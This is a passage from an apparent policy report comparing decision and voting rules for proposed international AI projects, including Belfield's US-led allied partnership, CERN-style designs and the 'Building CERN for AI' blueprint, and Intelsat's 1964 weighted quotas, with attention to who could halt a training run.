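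This is a good argument against racing, but it gives less support to MAGIC. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve safety both alone and in cooperation with others, which states could do without creating a monopoly. They also warn that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could rule the others. The same could happen if one member captured MAGIC. A single project removes lawful competitors, but its internal rules determine whether it also prevents domination.

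Forethought expects an international project to place greater limits on any individual country than a project run by the US government alone, to be more legitimate and to be more likely to share its benefits formally. It also expects an international project to be more bureaucratic, and the larger number of participants could make secrets harder to keep. An international project limits its strongest member only if the others can outvote or block it. MAGIC has no voting rule, so its supporters cannot yet claim that it would limit that member more than a national project would.

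*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* would concentrate most of the computing power for frontier AI in a few secure facilities under an international organisation, much as MAGIC would, but both the organisation and states could stop dangerous work. The organisation could cut off access to the chips and models it controls, while states could respond in steps, from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. This is meant to prevent the organisation, or anyone else, from becoming a tyrant.

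The drawback is that each state would have to judge when a case is extreme. A state that feared it was losing influence could call an ordinary training run dangerous, and intervening in another country's data centre could start the kind of war that Rendall and colleagues fear. Shared off-switches seem safer than unilateral action, provided the members agree beforehand how many of them must act together.

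Other proposals would keep the limit on computation but drop the monopoly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which any developer above a compute threshold would face audits of its models, security and governance, overseen by an international network of AI safety institutes. Several companies could continue to compete, and an auditor could compare their evidence. Like MAGIC, the treaty would need a judge, but an error by that judge would not misdirect the world's only advanced laboratory. But the companies would still have a reason to race up to whatever the auditors allowed.

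In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI, a research organisation that focuses on extinction risk from AI, compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. It finds the risk acceptable only where humanity builds an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and then probably uses it. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs.

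Whether to add a permitted developer to such a ban depends partly on how much one trusts the developer's judge. A laboratory like MAGIC could find out how to make AI safe, and the prospect of its results would give states a reason to accept the ban. But it would also be the one project still able to cause the catastrophe the ban exists to prevent. The ban looks safer without the laboratory if the judge is unreliable or captured by one member. A reliable judge would make the case for the laboratory considerably stronger, but neither the MAGIC paper nor *Taking control* describes one.

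## The US-led allied partnership (2024): consultation without votes

The MAGIC papers leave open who would judge the project's work. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, clearly puts the US government in charge of the project he proposes, a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI". He describes it in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he dated September 2024 and posted online in July 2025.

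The partnership would build very large computing clusters and use them to train frontier models, working toward AGI, which Belfield does not define. Likely members include the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft and OpenAI. The main reason to pool resources is cost. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training runs could require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, enough to put even the biggest companies at risk. The clusters would be in the United States, and the US national security community would secure them.

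### The decision rule

Belfield states his rule twice, first saying that voting or consensus is unlikely and that allies and companies would be "notified and consulted", with the US government ultimately deciding. The second version says they would be "notified or consulted" and would have no explicit decision-making rights within the project. He probably didn't intend a difference, but a treaty would have to use one wording or the other. With "or", the United States could meet its obligation by telling its allies about a training run on the day it starts.

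Belfield considers three alternatives: unanimity, a simple majority with one vote per state, and a system like the International Monetary Fund's, where each state has some basic votes and gets more for its contributions. He rejects them because they could cause gridlock or leave the US government outvoted. But a weighted system can avoid both risks. The 2026 proposal "Intelsat for AGI", for example, would give the United States a 52 per cent share, enough to win any simple-majority vote. His objection therefore applies more strongly to equal votes than to voting in general.

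In the four-member project described earlier, A needed at least one partner to pass a motion. Under Belfield's rule, A can pass one alone, and B, C and D can't block it even if they all agree. One advantage is that the members can't deadlock, so the US government could halt a dangerous run quickly, but no other government could halt one. Belfield doesn't specify who within the US government would decide, although he wants Congress and the courts to oversee the project.

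### What the F-35 partners bought

Belfield's closest analogy is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35 aircraft. The United States led it, Lockheed Martin was the main contractor, and eight allies paid to join at one of three levels. *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, lists what the allies committed to the development phase.

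| Level | Partners | Cash contribution | What it bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | United Kingdom | $2.06 billion | Ten posts in the programme office, some of them senior; a part in setting requirements and choosing the contractor |
| II | Italy, Netherlands | $1.03 billion and $800 million | The benefits common to all partners |
| III | Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark, Canada | $100 million to $175 million each | The common benefits, with one post each in the programme office and no direct vote on requirements |

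The common benefits included access to programme data, seats on management bodies, delivery ahead of later foreign buyers and a chance for local companies to compete for contracts. Belfield says the tiers also reflected how much technology a partner received and its ability to bid for contracts, but GAO found less difference between them. Staff from every partner country could see most of the same information, and companies generally had to compete for contracts, however much their government had paid. Paying more mostly bought influence over the design.

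The F-35 programme therefore gave Britain, its leading ally, more than any partner would be guaranteed under Belfield's rule. British officers helped to decide what the aircraft had to do, and they worked in the programme office, where they could see whether development was going to plan. An AI partnership could do the same by placing allied staff with the teams that train and test the models. The staff would have no vote, but their governments would know enough about the work to raise specific objections.

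Britain had less influence when the partners disagreed. Under the *JSF IOT&E MOU*, an agreement between the US and British defence ministries on testing the aircraft, the executive committee has two voting American members and one British member. If the committee can't reach a timely decision, testing continues under an American director. The United States also investigates accidents, while other participants may observe and advise. Continuing during a dispute may be acceptable for test flights, but a cautious partner would most want to avoid that default in a training run.

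The F-35 analogy is also weaker on cost than Belfield suggests. He puts the aircraft's initial research and development at $400 billion and compares this with the cost of a future AI cluster. GAO's 2003 estimate for the development phase was about $33 billion, of which the partners covered 14 per cent, and they were not obliged to share cost increases. Belfield estimates that the cost of a frontier cluster rises about tenfold with each generation of models, so an ally that paid a fixed sum would soon be a minor funder.

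### Leaving instead of voting

Belfield thinks the allies would still have some power. He expects them to negotiate terms before joining, raise concerns later, and leave if they are unhappy, which he describes using the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "voice" and "exit". The US government would therefore have to keep most of them more or less supportive.

An ally's threat to leave is stronger if its contribution is hard to replace. The strongest examples are in the chip supply chain, where the Netherlands has ASML, which makes essential chipmaking machines, and Taiwan has TSMC, which makes the chips. Belfield notes that advanced chips go out of date within years or even months, so the United States couldn't rely on a stockpile. Money, researchers and electricity are probably easier to replace, so an ally that supplies only those would need others to leave with it for its threat to carry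 much weight.

An ally must also be able to bear the consequences of leaving. Belfield concedes that East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence against China, and he doubts they could replace that protection. Taiwan could do great damage by leaving, but it may be the member least able to risk doing so.

A threat to leave is more credible if the allies can build something themselves. Belfield suggests a rival project without the United States, though he calls it very much a second-best option. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that Europe and other "bridge powers" could probably pool enough computing power to produce frontier models in the next few years, but would need much more investment to keep up. It adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.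 That figure overstates how many the allies could count on, because it includes people who have moved to the United States.

EFAI's funding so far is far smaller than the reported €100 billion European proposal Belfield had in mind, with a first phase worth just over €1 billion. Fighter aircraft offer a precedent here too, since Britain and Italy are developing their next fighter with Japan rather than the United States. But Japan aims to deploy it only by 2035, according to UK Defence Journal's *Japan plans new missile for fighter jet project with Britain*. An AI alternative that took a decade would have little influence on a training run lasting months.

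Withdrawal can also be expensive. A Canadian official said in testimony on openparliament.ca that Canada had promised $550 million to the F-35 programme and would still owe its partners a significant sum if it left. Canadian companies would finish their existing contracts but get no new ones, according to other testimony on the site.

Once a model exists, leaving achieves much less. The weights are in an American data centre under American guard, so the US government can keep using them even if the Netherlands objects, while an ally that leaves loses its access. Belfield mentions a precedent in a footnote. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States excluded them from its decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war.

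The United States can also cut off an ally that wants to stay. Turkey committed $175 million to developing the F-35, and Congress later restricted funds for delivering the aircraft to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2020).

An ally can still affect the next model. The F-35 partners signed a separate agreement for each phase, so they could bargain again each time. Aviation International News' *JSF Partners Craft Technology MOU* (2006) reported that the United States would negotiate new technology-sharing agreements before the production phase. Britain in particular had worried that it would not get the technology it needed to maintain and modify its aircraft. Belfield expects the AI partnership to decide on a new cluster every one to two years, so its members would have similar opportunities. But their leverage would shrink if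 the latest model could do the work of allied researchers or were so capable that the United States no longer urgently needed the next one, and this is the most important case for a project that aims at AGI.

Two technical choices could give the allies more power. Belfield considers sending the weights to licensed organisations in member countries, instead of only offering access through an interface. An ally with a copy could keep using the model after leaving the partnership, unless someone made sure it deleted the copy. Elsewhere, he describes chips that begin a training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically, which he calls "akin to distributing a veto". He proposes this to discourage smuggling and doesn't apply it to the partnership. If the partnership used such chips, each ally could prevent a run from starting, but not necessarily stop one already under way.

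*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), one of the few later papers to discuss Belfield's plan, groups it with other international proposals that depend on technology too immature for governance, including enforcement built into hardware. This criticism matters more for any check the allies could use from a distance than for the US government's own control of the partnership, since the US government would hold the buildings and the machines.

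### Five phases, one decision-maker

Belfield expects the partnership to grow in five phases. In the first, the states agree on the funding, private partners and location of a pilot project, and promise to buy the next generation of chips. Each ally can refuse to sign at this point. In the second, the partnership trains a frontier model, assesses its risks before, during and after training, and gives the members access. In the third, if the pilot succeeds, the partnership builds a larger cluster and trains the next model. Allies can hold back new money, but they get no new rights over the old cluster.

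The fourth phase brings in the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers would sell their best chips preferentially, and perhaps eventually only, to the partnership, though Belfield would not ban outside developers from training frontier models. After training a model, the partnership could sell or transfer the chips it used to licensed organisations in member countries and move on to the next generation. Most allies would find it harder to leave because they would lose access to the newest chips.

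In the fifth phase, the partnership makes agreements with adversaries, above all China. These countries would not join, but they might receive redacted safety results and perhaps inspect the project to check that it posed no threat to them. None of the five phases takes a decision away from the US government. In the last phase, China might gain a treaty right to inspect the project while the allies that paid for it could still only give advice.

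### Belfield's ranking

Belfield uses seven criteria to rank his proposed partnership, a project run by private companies, and one run by a single government. Some of the criteria produce the same order.

| Criteria | First place | Second place | Last place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy; safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a race; peacefulness; resistance to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
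| Security | National | Allied | Private |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

These ranks are his judgements, and he acknowledges that the field has no consensus on the question. They also don't show how far apart the options are. Last place on feasibility could outweigh all five first places if the partnership never starts.

Events since 2024 support the low feasibility ranking. The Fable 5 shutdown cut off US allies too. Sofi (2026) argues in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* that the United States has locked out its partners in AUKUS, its security pact with Britain and Australia. Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI supply chains, has had few tangible outcomes, according to ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

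Belfield's first-place rankings for safety and resistance to misuse are harder to accept. He bases them partly on the project "including several decision-makers", but his decision rule leaves only one. His argument about secrecy is stronger. A joint project would have to tell its members when a training run will start, how long it will last, and how much computation and which data it will use. This would make it harder for a US president to misuse the project in secret, even if the allies had no votes. However, the allies still could not stop a misuse that the president was willing to defend in public.

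### Safety, stopping and withdrawal

The partnership has no safety body of its own. Belfield defines a safe project as one that deploys advanced AI only after rigorous tests show it is safe and aligned, but he doesn't name anyone to judge the tests. He suggests that an International AI Agency, which he proposes separately, "could oversee" the partnership. The agency would set standards and monitor compliance, but he gives it no power to halt the partnership's work. He also suggests that national regulators might approve companies' training runs in advance and halt those that break the rules. If those regulators also supervised the partnership, its supervisors would belong to the government that runs it.

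Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement could provide a stronger check. Its members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that comply with the agency's safeguards. If the agency found that the partnership had violated the safeguards, Taiwan would in principle have to stop such exports to the United States. This would replace a vague threat to leave with a duty with a defined trigger, and Taiwan could point to the rule instead of taking all the blame. Belfield does not apply the agreement to the partnership in this way, and the United States might refuse to join on those terms. Chips already delivered would also keep working.

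The proposal also has no rule for stopping a training run. The pilot would include tests during training, but Belfield doesn't specify which results would end the run. The US government could stop the run at any time under its general power to decide, while an ally alarmed by the test results could only ask it to do so.

Belfield writes that allies "could always withdraw" but gives no terms for doing so. Even the F-35 testing agreement has a section on withdrawal and termination. An AI partnership would need to settle how much notice an ally must give, whether it gets any money back, and what happens to its staff and any copy of the weights. The notice period matters most for leverage, because if an ally had to keep supplying chips for a year after giving notice, the project could finish another model before the withdrawal had any effect.

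## Designs modelled on CERN

Many people who want states to build or study AI together call their idea a "CERN for AI", but few would copy CERN's rules. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, every member state has one vote, however much it pays. Under Belfield's plan, by contrast, allied governments could advise the project but not vote on it.

### How CERN votes

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN's founding treaty, puts a Council in charge. Each member sends up to two delegates, who share its vote. One represents the government and the other the country's scientists, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. Contributions depend on national income, so a large, rich country pays far more than a small, poor one for the same vote. A state loses its vote if it owes more than two years' contributions, unless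 two thirds of the members agree that its failure to pay was beyond its control.

Most decisions require a simple majority, but the most important require a larger one. The table is based on 23 members, the number CERN had when Elliot Jones wrote about it in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*, a Chatham House collection by Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues (2024).

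| Decision | Majority required | Votes, with 23 members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary policy | More than half of the members present and voting | 12 if all vote, 7 at the smallest valid meeting |
| Budget | Two thirds of the members present and voting | 16 if all vote, 8 at the smallest valid meeting |
| Starting or changing a research programme; appointing or dismissing the Director-General | Two thirds of all members | 16 |
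| Admitting a new member; amending the treaty | All members | 23 |

It takes eight members to block a new programme. Because the threshold counts all members, staying away has the same effect as voting no. Members also choose which programmes to join and pay for. Changing a programme requires the votes of two thirds of its participants and two thirds of all members. If six states take part, any three of them can block a change that the other twenty members want.

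The Director-General runs the laboratory, attends the Council without a vote and may not take instructions from any government. Eight of the 23 states can block the Director-General's dismissal.

CERN's treaty does not specify who can halt an accelerator in an emergency. The Director-General presumably can, as chief executive. If the Director-General refused, the Council could probably order a pause by simple majority, as a matter of technical policy. But if the pause counted as a change to the programme, it would need 16 votes instead of 12. This ambiguity matters little at CERN because running an accelerator for another month is unlikely to endanger anyone. In an AI project, members who wanted to continue a training run would have strong reason to argue for the higher threshold.

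### The blueprint's boards

The most detailed plan to use the CERN name is *Building CERN for AI*, which Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Its goal is "trustworthy general-purpose AI", meaning reliable systems that can handle many tasks, rather than AGI. But the institution should eventually be able to advance the world's most capable systems, so its members could face the same decisions as members of an AGI project. *Building CERN for AI* puts the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, most of it for data centres. The founders would be European Union (EU) countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

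A Member Representative Board, with one political representative per country, would have ultimate control. It would appoint the Executive Director, set the terms of membership, and approve important releases and large increases in scale. Votes could be "partly weighted" by investment, and major decisions would require a weighted supermajority. The blueprint does not specify how much of the vote would depend on investment and leaves at least some thresholds for the founders to negotiate.

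The mix strongly affects the outcome of a vote. In the four-member project described earlier, A pays half the costs, B and C pay a fifth each, and D pays a tenth. The table shows what happens to a motion that needs two thirds of the votes.

| How members share the votes | A's votes out of 100 | Can A block alone? | Smallest groups that can pass the motion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally, as at CERN | 25 | No | Any three members |
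| Half equally, half by investment | 37.5 | Yes | A and any two others |
| A tenth equally, the rest by investment | 47.5 | Yes | A+B, A+C |

A would lose its veto only if the members shared at least two thirds of the votes equally. B and D together could block a training run only under the first of the two weighted arrangements in the table. Both arrangements fit the blueprint's wording, so a government could not tell from the blueprint which one it would get.

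The European Commission might have an extra seat on the board to break ties. If all four members voted, they could tie only if votes were allocated entirely equally or entirely by investment, so they could not tie under the mix that the blueprint suggests. The extra seat would make little difference to major decisions, which need a supermajority, because a tie falls short of one.

Some strategic decisions, such as expansion, could require a supermajority of both the founders and the full membership, so new members could never outvote the founders on them. A supermajority of the board would also have to approve each government's choice of representative. A minority of members could therefore block a nominee they expected to be difficult, and the blueprint has no rule for that country's vote in the meantime.

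Two boards of experts would advise the governments:

- The **Mission Alignment Board** would audit the institution and publish parts of its findings without interference from management. The governments would choose its first members. After that, members would propose their own successors, subject to the governments' approval.
- The **Scaling and Deployment Board** would advise on larger training efforts and on releases. It would help to write the safety rules and check whether staff follow them. The governments would appoint its members at staggered intervals, and the Executive Director would have no authority over them.

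Companies would have no vote. They could advise, pay for particular programmes in return for part of the intellectual property, and license finished models. Keeping companies off the main board would help prevent private interests from capturing the institution, which is one of the plan's aims. However, a company that pays for a programme would still influence what the institution works on, and the plan relies on private money from the start.

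The blueprint also departs from CERN's legal form. It recommends a Joint Undertaking, a type of research partnership under EU law, because a treaty organisation would take too long to set up. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, used this form and began operating ten months after it was proposed. However, EU institutions could presumably amend the rules of such a body without the consent of founders outside the EU, whereas at CERN every member must accept an amendment.

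### Who could approve, release or stop a model

Each research programme would begin with a three-month trial, during which its director would refine and defend the plan. A panel of outside experts would then make a recommendation, and the institution's leadership would decide whether to go ahead. The governments would vote only on "significant scaling and dissemination decisions" that the Scaling and Deployment Board proposes.

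The word "significant" therefore determines whether the governments vote. The blueprint does not define it with a compute threshold or specify who interprets it. If the leadership does, it could split one large increase in compute into several small ones and never need a vote. The blueprint also leaves unclear whether the governments could approve a run that the experts had declined to propose. If they couldn't, the Scaling and Deployment Board would have a veto. But the blueprint describes the board's recommendations as advisory, so the governments are probably meant to be free to overrule it.

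The rules for release are more specific. At first the institution would publish its models for anyone to use. When models became too dangerous to publish, approved companies could license the weights. The most dangerous models would stay inside the institution, which would sell access to them through an interface. This sequence is sensible, but licensing may be riskier than it looks, because each company with a copy of the weights is another target for theft.

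No board has an express power to stop work on safety grounds. The closest provision would make the Scaling and Deployment Board and the Director of Security jointly responsible for ensuring that staff follow the safety rules in daily operations. The board could report a breach it discovered during a training run, but the blueprint does not empower it to suspend the run. The Director of Security might be reluctant to act against the Executive Director, who could dismiss him.

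The Executive Director would have "overriding power" over internal decisions, and so could stop a training run at once. The governments could replace an Executive Director who refused to stop one, but choosing a successor takes time. If the governments disagreed, an increase in scale that still needed their approval could not begin, but one they had already approved would continue.

The blueprint proposes a Responsible Governance Plan that could fix this later. The plan would set out in advance which new checks come into force when AI reaches certain capabilities. It could, for example, let the Scaling and Deployment Board suspend any run once a model became useful for making biological weapons. One passage requires both the Executive Director and the governments to approve the plan, while another mentions only the governments. Under the first version, the Executive Director could veto a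 rule that let the experts overrule him.

The blueprint would allow the institution to suspend a member's vote, or expel the member, for "deliberate obstruction" of the mission. This is a reasonable response to a government that sabotages the project, but members who wanted to proceed might also treat a government as obstructive if it repeatedly voted against training runs it thought were dangerous. Drafters could prevent this abuse with a clause stating that no vote on safety counts as obstruction.

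### One name for different institutions

Jones discusses a different institution under the same name, which would mainly do research on AI safety, with its own computing power and privileged access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It probably wouldn't control the most capable models, so its members would rarely have to decide whether to continue a dangerous training run. Like the AI Safety Project of Ho and colleagues, it would depend on companies choosing to share what they know, unless the law required them to.

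Jones suggests CERN's Council as a template, and it is a more natural model here because the stakes of each vote would be lower. He argues that a broad membership with equal votes would protect the institution from companies and from any single state. As evidence, he cites the Council's suspension of Russia's observer status in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. This example is weaker than it seems, because Russia was not a member and had no vote. Jones also describes the Council as deciding by simple majority, but programmes, budgets and new members require higher thresholds.

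The people he cites disagree on how open the institution should be. Gary Marcus, a computer scientist, wants it to follow the principle of scientific openness. Ian Hogarth, who chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, wants researchers to work in a controlled and centralised environment without a profit motive. An institution like Marcus's would publish most of its results, while one like Hogarth's might keep its best models secret.

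In Europe, the name "CERN for AI" was originally more about science policy. The research network CLAIRE has used it since 2018 for publicly owned computing infrastructure and research, according to its *CERN for AI*. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki objected that earlier proposals had focused too narrowly on the use of AI in science and academia. Their think tank proposes a laboratory that could one day compete at the frontier.

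*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes several meanings of "CERN for AI", including an institute that tests models, a way to secure computing power for Europe and a joint project to build frontier models. It argues for an inspection agency instead, and predicts that a new European laboratory would stay two or three generations behind the leading companies unless they paused. Petropoulos and colleagues are more hopeful, pointing to the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with comparatively modest resources. If the post is right, the missing power to stop a training run matters less, because the laboratory would mostly repeat what companies had already done. The blueprint's safety rules would matter most if the laboratory succeeded as planned.

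Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who advised on *Building CERN for AI*, has called for a more detailed proposal. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he says the main obstacle is the lack of a plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries. *Building CERN for AI* supplies many of the details but omits vote shares, which large and small countries would probably argue about most.

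### What the European Commission has set up

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024. According to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*, the Commission intends to deliver it through RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) describes RAISE as a "virtual institute" that coordinates researchers, computing power, data and funding. It would link existing laboratories rather than create a central one. The pilot began in November 2025 with €108 million, less than half a per cent of what Petropoulos and colleagues want for their institution.

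The strategy promises "an appropriate governance structure" that represents scientists, member states and companies, with an academic advisory board and a secretariat. It contains no voting rule. In June 2026 the Commission was still seeking scientists for the advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). The Commission runs the pilot through EU funding programmes, so for now it makes most decisions. It plans to work out long-term governance with member states and others under the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*.

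In October 2026, Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and others made pledges to RAISE under a scheme that accepts computing power, data and access to models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. As part of RAISE, CERN and Mistral will develop a large AI model for physics.

The Commission has other projects closer to building frontier AI, but they work through competitions rather than a council of states. In June 2026 it chose a consortium led by Domyn, an Italian company, to develop a model with more than 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in all 24 official EU languages. The consortium will make the model openly available (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*), so the decision to release it came before anyone had tested the finished model. That is probably harmless if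 the model lags behind others that are already public, but it would be a poor precedent for a more capable one.

The Commission also invited consortia to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for training and running advanced models, with up to €10 billion of public money. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, decisions on the bids were expected by early 2027. Participating member states would match the EU's funding, but funding a centre does not in itself give a government a say over what users train there.

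EFAI, the planned European research laboratory, is more like a joint project. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. If its founders have not yet agreed how the states will vote as shareholders, they have only a few months left.

Critics of RAISE disagree about what should replace it. In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens of CAIRNE, a confederation of AI laboratories, call for a large pan-European research centre. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* describes their centre as treaty-based and publicly controlled. The Centre for Future Generations, which published the blueprint, thinks the Commission is trying to do too much at once. In its *The RAISE trilemma*, Max Reddel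 asks the Commission to choose between giving academics computing power, funding ambitious outside research and building a true frontier laboratory. Only the laboratory would give governments a frontier training run to vote on.

### Equal votes and open science

The main criticism of the analogy is that CERN's rules suit physics better than AI. CERN's treaty bans military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Its members therefore have little to fear from losing a vote, since no state gains a weapon from the outcome. Advanced AI has both civilian and military uses, so publishing a model could give every state a weapon.

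Equal votes would also be harder for the largest funders to accept. With CERN's rules and 23 members, the eight smallest contributors could block a training run that the others had almost entirely paid for. Sixteen members could also approve a run that the largest funders were paying for but considered dangerous. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, gave more influence to the members with most at stake by tying votes to use of its system.

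Jones adds that AI safety involves questions about values and effects on society that pure science cannot settle. He shares Ho and colleagues' concern that outside access could make companies' models less secure. He also thinks rivalry between the United States and China makes a new international body harder to create than it was after the Second World War.

The blueprint keeps international cooperation but gives up CERN's equal votes and full openness. Votes would depend partly on investment, and work would be open by default, with exceptions for sensitive work. After the trial period, the leadership would assign each programme to a lower or upper security tier. Lower-tier work could take place at universities and companies across Europe. Upper-tier work would almost always stay with in-house teams and involve very few outsiders. Full members would have access to the upper-tier models. Partial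 members would pay less, have no vote and see only less sensitive work.

These precautions would make theft harder, but they would also make oversight harder where it matters most, because the public and the partial members would know least about the most dangerous programmes. To compensate, the proposal includes protection for whistleblowers, partly public audits and disclosure of what models can do while they are still in training. It would also let the governments' expert advisers see enough of the work to give useful advice.

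The leadership decides what is sensitive, which is a weakness in the design. A manager could move a programme to the upper tier to avoid criticism as well as to prevent theft. The blueprint treats hiding information without a clear security reason as grounds for ending a programme, but it doesn't name anyone to judge the reason. The Mission Alignment Board would be a natural choice, provided its members had security clearance and could move a programme back to the lower tier.

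## How voting worked in Intelsat from 1964

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, gave most of the votes to the United States, the member that expected to use the network most, rather than giving members equal votes as CERN does. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents the early Intelsat as a promising model for an AGI project, and the 2026 proposal "Intelsat for AGI" borrows Intelsat's weighted votes and US majority.

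In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. By Forethought's account, the United States wanted a quick success that would win over developing countries. It also feared that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would otherwise build a private network that served only rich countries. Congress created the company COMSAT in 1962 to set up a global system with other nations, and the founding states signed Intelsat's interim agreement in August 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. A second agreement replaced the interim rules in 1973, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

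### The votes of 1964

Each member had a quota, a percentage that set its votes and its share of the costs and satellites. The negotiators based the quotas on expected telephone traffic. Forethought notes that they also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

An annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) lists the quotas. The United States had 61 per cent. The fifteen European states listed had 30.5 per cent between them, including 8.4 for Britain and 6.1 each for France and West Germany. Canada had 3.75 per cent, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.

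A committee of members governed the system. A member needed a quota of at least 1.5 per cent for a seat, so Ireland, with 0.35 per cent, could vote only as part of a group. The committee had to try to reach unanimity, and Forethought reports that it usually succeeded. When it failed, it decided ordinary matters by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could win alone. Members with at least 8.5 votes besides the largest member's had to be present for a quorum, but they did not have to agree with the largest member.

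Fourteen kinds of decision needed wider support, including those on the type of satellite, the main budget categories, large contracts, launches and the charges for using the system. The members in favour had to hold at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member, the United States, which had 61, so a motion needed 73.5 votes. The other members had only 39 between them, which gave the United States a veto. But it also needed 12.5 votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan could supply only 8.5, so at least four had to come from Europe.

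The European states could therefore block these decisions if they voted together. A block needed more than 26.5 of their 30.5 votes, so any one of Britain, France or West Germany could end it by changing sides. The Europeans had already insisted on negotiating together, while COMSAT preferred to deal with them one by one, according to the March 1964 *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*.

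Most of the fourteen decisions concern building, spending and launching. The list does not include switching off a working satellite, so presumably the United States could order or refuse this by simple majority. If an AGI project copied the list, its smaller members would have a say in starting a training run but not in stopping one.

### The 60-day rule

During Intelsat's first two phases, the experimental satellite of 1965 and the basic global coverage planned for late 1967, the higher requirement of 12.5 extra votes could drop to 8.5. It dropped if the committee had not agreed within 60 days of a proposal on a budget category, a contract, a launch or the choice of satellite for basic global coverage.

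Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 votes, exactly the number the United States needed from other members to end a European block after 60 days. If Japan withheld its two votes, the others needed European votes to replace them. Britain had only 8.4 votes, so it and the United States could not pass a motion by themselves. The match between the threshold and the three countries' votes was probably deliberate, since the United States had insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe, according to Forethought.

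Under the rule, waiting reduced the support that the United States needed but did not make any proposal pass automatically. If the United States could not get the 8.5 votes, the committee still had no decision and the work in question could not go ahead.

In the four-member project described earlier, A (50 votes) and D (10) want a training run that B and C oppose. Under this rule, a motion would need A's votes plus 12.5, so A and D would be 2.5 votes short. After 60 days, they would need only 8.5 votes beyond A's, and D's 10 would be enough, so B and C could delay the run but not prevent it.

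Such a delay would be useful if the members spent it testing the previous model or letting outside experts examine the plans. But A and D would know from the start that they only had to wait, so they would have little reason to offer B and C better safeguards. A drafter could avoid this by keeping the higher threshold for decisions that members challenge on safety grounds and lowering it only for commercial disputes. The members would then need someone to judge which disputes are really about safety.

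### How newcomers changed the balance

Any state that belonged to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, could join Intelsat. When a new member joined, existing members' quotas shrank in proportion. The agreement capped the newcomers' combined original quotas at 17 per cent, so no founder could lose more than 17 per cent of its share this way.

Forethought says that the United States started with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5. These figures are inconsistent, because 83 per cent of 60.1 is 49.9. The annex gives 61.0 in both English and French, and 83 per cent of 61.0 is 50.6. The 60.1 is probably a slip, but it matters because the United States could have lost an ordinary vote with 49.9 per cent if every other member opposed it, which could not happen with 50.6. Its quota could fall below 50.6 only in other ways, for example if COMSAT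 chose not to pay its part of additional contributions.

The table shows the votes at the start and after the greatest possible dilution, if no quota changes for any other reason.

| Members | Votes in 1964 | Votes once newcomers hold 17 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Fifteen European states | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

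The thresholds of 12.5 and 8.5 votes stayed the same while quotas shrank as new members joined. Canada, Australia and Japan had started with exactly 8.5 votes together, so once the first newcomer joined, however small its quota, they could no longer end a European block by themselves. They then needed votes from the newcomers or from a European state.

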